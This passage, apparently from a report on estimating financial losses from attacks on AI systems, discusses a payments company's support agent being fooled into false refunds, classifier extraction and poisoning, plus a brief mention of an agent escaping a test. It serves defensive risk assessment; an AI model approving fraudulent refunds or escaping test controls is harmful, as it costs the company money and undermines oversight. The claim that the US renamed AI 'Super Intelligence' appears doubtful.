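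The fraud classifier needs a different rule because the company creates a new version every week and cannot repeat the whole assessment each time. The company tests each version on a fixed set of bank-confirmed payments and makes a new estimate only if the results shift or it changes the classifier's features or training method.

### Testing the estimates against experience

Back-testing, which compares past forecasts with what later happened, takes too long to be of much use for rare losses. The company expects a combined 0.38 poisonings and extractions a year. Even if that estimate is correct, there is a 15% chance of five years without either, and the company would need almost eight years without either to reject the estimate at the usual 5% level.

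Back-testing the value at risk has the same problem. If the 95% figure is correct, the company has a 77% chance of staying within it for five years in a row. If the true chance of exceeding it is 15% a year, three times what the company believes, the company still has a 44% chance of staying within it for all five years.

Near misses provide more data, because the company can compare every stage of an attack with its forecast instead of only the final loss. Suppose a year of scenario A looks like this:

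| Stage | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack campaigns | 12 | 12 |
| Campaigns in which the agent approves a false refund | 4.7 | 10 |
| Campaigns that cause a loss | 2.4 | 2 |

The number of losses is close to the forecast only because two errors cancelled out. The agent is much easier to fool than the company assumed. If the assumption were right, ten or more of 12 campaigns would succeed only about once in 400 years. Staff stopped 80% of the successful campaigns instead of the expected half. If those staff left and the rate fell to half, the company could expect five loss events a year.

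Exercises can test the assumptions about detection. In scenario C, a thief has an estimated 36% chance of copying the classifier unnoticed. If testers attempt five unannounced extractions and complete all of them unnoticed, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because a correct estimate would give that result only 0.6% of the time. If staff catch all five, the estimate could still be right, since that would happen 11% of the time.

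The company can also check the judgement of the people who supply its estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. Losses are too rare for this comparison, but the company has new test results every month. Before each test, analysts state the probability of various results, such as fewer than nine successes. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not.

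For example, an analyst assigns probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% to three possible results, and only the first occurs. The score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.14. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, but several questions per test would produce dozens of forecasts a year. A good score is only indirect evidence of how well an analyst forecasts criminals' behaviour, because the analyst may understand the support agent well but know little about fraudsters.

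Replaying a past incident can reveal missing scenarios. The analyst checks whether the assessment, as it stood before the incident, included such an event and whether the monitoring would have caught it. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported are a useful case for scenario C, because they used so many accounts that a daily limit of 10,000 queries per account would not have stopped them. The company's original list had no scenario for an agent that escapes from a test, and replaying the break-in at Hugging Face would have exposed that gap.

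The analyst has to ignore anything people learned only after the incident, which is hard to do. Famous incidents also tend to be severe, so replaying them cannot correct an estimate of how often losses occur.

### Rewards for better readings

An indicator becomes less informative once staff gain from improving it, because they can often change the reading without changing the risk. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose the payments company pays its security team a bonus if the attack success rate falls below 0.5%. The team studies the four test emails that succeeded and blocks the exact wording of three. The next test of the same 400 emails produces one success, a rate of 0.25%, and the model's estimate of the expected annual loss from refund fraud falls from $73,000 to $22,000. Fraudsters who use different wording still succeed 1% of the time, so the true expected loss has not changed.

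The team could also earn the bonus by making the agent refuse more requests. That really would reduce the risk, but the agent would also turn away more genuine customers. The number of near misses is especially easy to lower without reducing the risk, because staff can stop reporting them.

The company can keep both the bonus and the indicator by having somebody outside the team write new attacks for each test and keep them secret until it begins. If old attacks succeed 0.25% of the time and new ones 1%, the model should use the 1%, and the gap shows how far the team has adapted to the old test. Reporting false refusals beside the success rate would show whether the agent had simply become unhelpful. The Federal Reserve warns of a similar conflict when a model's builders and checkers have different incentives.

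### What a reviewer should ask

The Federal Reserve's term for a serious review is "effective challenge". The reviewers need the expertise to find mistakes, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to have them corrected. For an assessment of attacks on AI systems, these questions are a good start:

| Question | Sign of failure | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Where did each input come from? | Nobody can name the test, log or expert behind a figure | Pick five inputs and ask for the records |
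| How did the test result become a yearly frequency? | The attack success rate appears as a yearly probability | Ask how many attempts a year the calculation assumes |
| How uncertain are the inputs? | Single figures without ranges | Repeat the calculation with both ends of each range |
| Do the security measurements affect the result? | The expected loss hardly moves when a measurement changes | Halve the attack success rate and recalculate |
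| Why should the losses be independent? | The simulation assumes it without giving a reason | List the suppliers, accounts and data that the scenarios share |

The payments company would not pass every check. It assumes that staff stop half of the successful refund campaigns, but no test supports that figure. If they stop only a quarter, the expected annual loss from refund fraud is $110,000 instead of $73,000. The quarterly exercise would provide the missing evidence.

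Using an attack's success rate as its yearly probability can make the expected loss far too low. A 1% chance of a $30,800 loss each year comes to $308, less than 0.5% of the company's estimate. The mistake is easy to overlook because success rates and yearly probabilities are both percentages, and "a 1% risk" sounds reasonable.

Ranges matter most when they could change a decision. Halving the query limit costs $40,000 a year and saves $58,000 a year if criminals attempt one extraction every two years. It costs more than it saves if attempts occur less than about once every three years, and the company's range for their frequency extends to once every ten. A reviewer who saw only the $58,000 could not know that the decision depends on a guess about how often attempts occur.

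The company does pass the check on security measurements, because halving the attack success rate reduces the expected loss from refund fraud to $41,000. In Enríquez's example, by contrast, removing all of the system's resistance changed the result by less than $100.

The assumption that attacks occur independently is harder to check because the output can look normal even when the assumption is wrong. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider risks across models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A reviewer should expect either a calculation like the payments company's, which made poisoning more likely in years with an extraction, or a reason for leaving it out.

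### What authorities expect

Five documents are the most relevant to a financial firm assessing attacks on AI systems. The three American ones are voluntary, and only one of the five calls for losses to be stated in money.

| Document | Whom it concerns | Binding? | Does it require a figure in money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury's AI risk framework, February 2026 | Financial firms of any size | No | No |
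| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2), April 2026 | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No | No |
| OCC examiner framework (Bulletin 2026-54), November 2026 | Examiners of national banks and some other institutions | No | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU financial firms | Yes | Past losses from major incidents, on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |

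The Treasury's framework is the most detailed. It adapts the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI risk framework to financial services, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services, counts 230 control objectives in it (*Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF*, 2026). Only 21 apply to a firm at the first of four stages of AI adoption, and all 230 at the last.

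KPMG notes that the framework is not a risk assessment. A firm could meet 229 of the 230 objectives and still face a large loss from the one it missed, so the number of objectives met cannot replace an estimate of its risk. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) still expects the document to become a reference for examinations, audits and contract negotiations.

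Three banking agencies issued the model risk guidance to replace their 2011 guidance. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic. A bank with the payments company's systems could apply the guidance to the fraud classifier and probably to the loss simulation, but not to the support agent, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that these technologies are new and changing quickly, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. It also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance.

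The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November. Its framework covers generative and agentic AI and uses the US government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". A second National Law Review article lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and model extraction among the threats the OCC identifies, so the framework includes all three classes of attack.

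OCC examiners are to judge an AI system by the consequences of a failure and by how much it can do on its own, not by how sophisticated it is. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. The support agent would probably be in Tier 1, because it pays refunds without human approval. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula, and the tiers, like the colours in a risk matrix, cannot be used to calculate a loss estimate.

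The framework is more useful for checking assumptions about staff. As National Law Review reports, human oversight may be ineffective if reviewers must approve too many actions or have too little time to intervene. That is a good reason to measure the share of false refunds that staff stop instead of assuming that a human check works.

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it is not enough to justify a formal supervisory finding. But an AI failure can still put a bank in breach of existing laws, such as consumer protection laws.

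The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is binding and has applied since January 2025. Article 8 requires all but the smallest financial firms to assess the risk after each major change to their systems, so these firms are legally required to reassess after some of the payments company's triggers. Under Article 11, the same firms must estimate their total annual costs and losses from major computer incidents if their supervisor asks. The estimate covers losses that have already occurred, so a firm can comply without forecasting the cost of an attack.

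An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the payments company's classifier would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the risk management that the Act requires covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the organisation's own losses.
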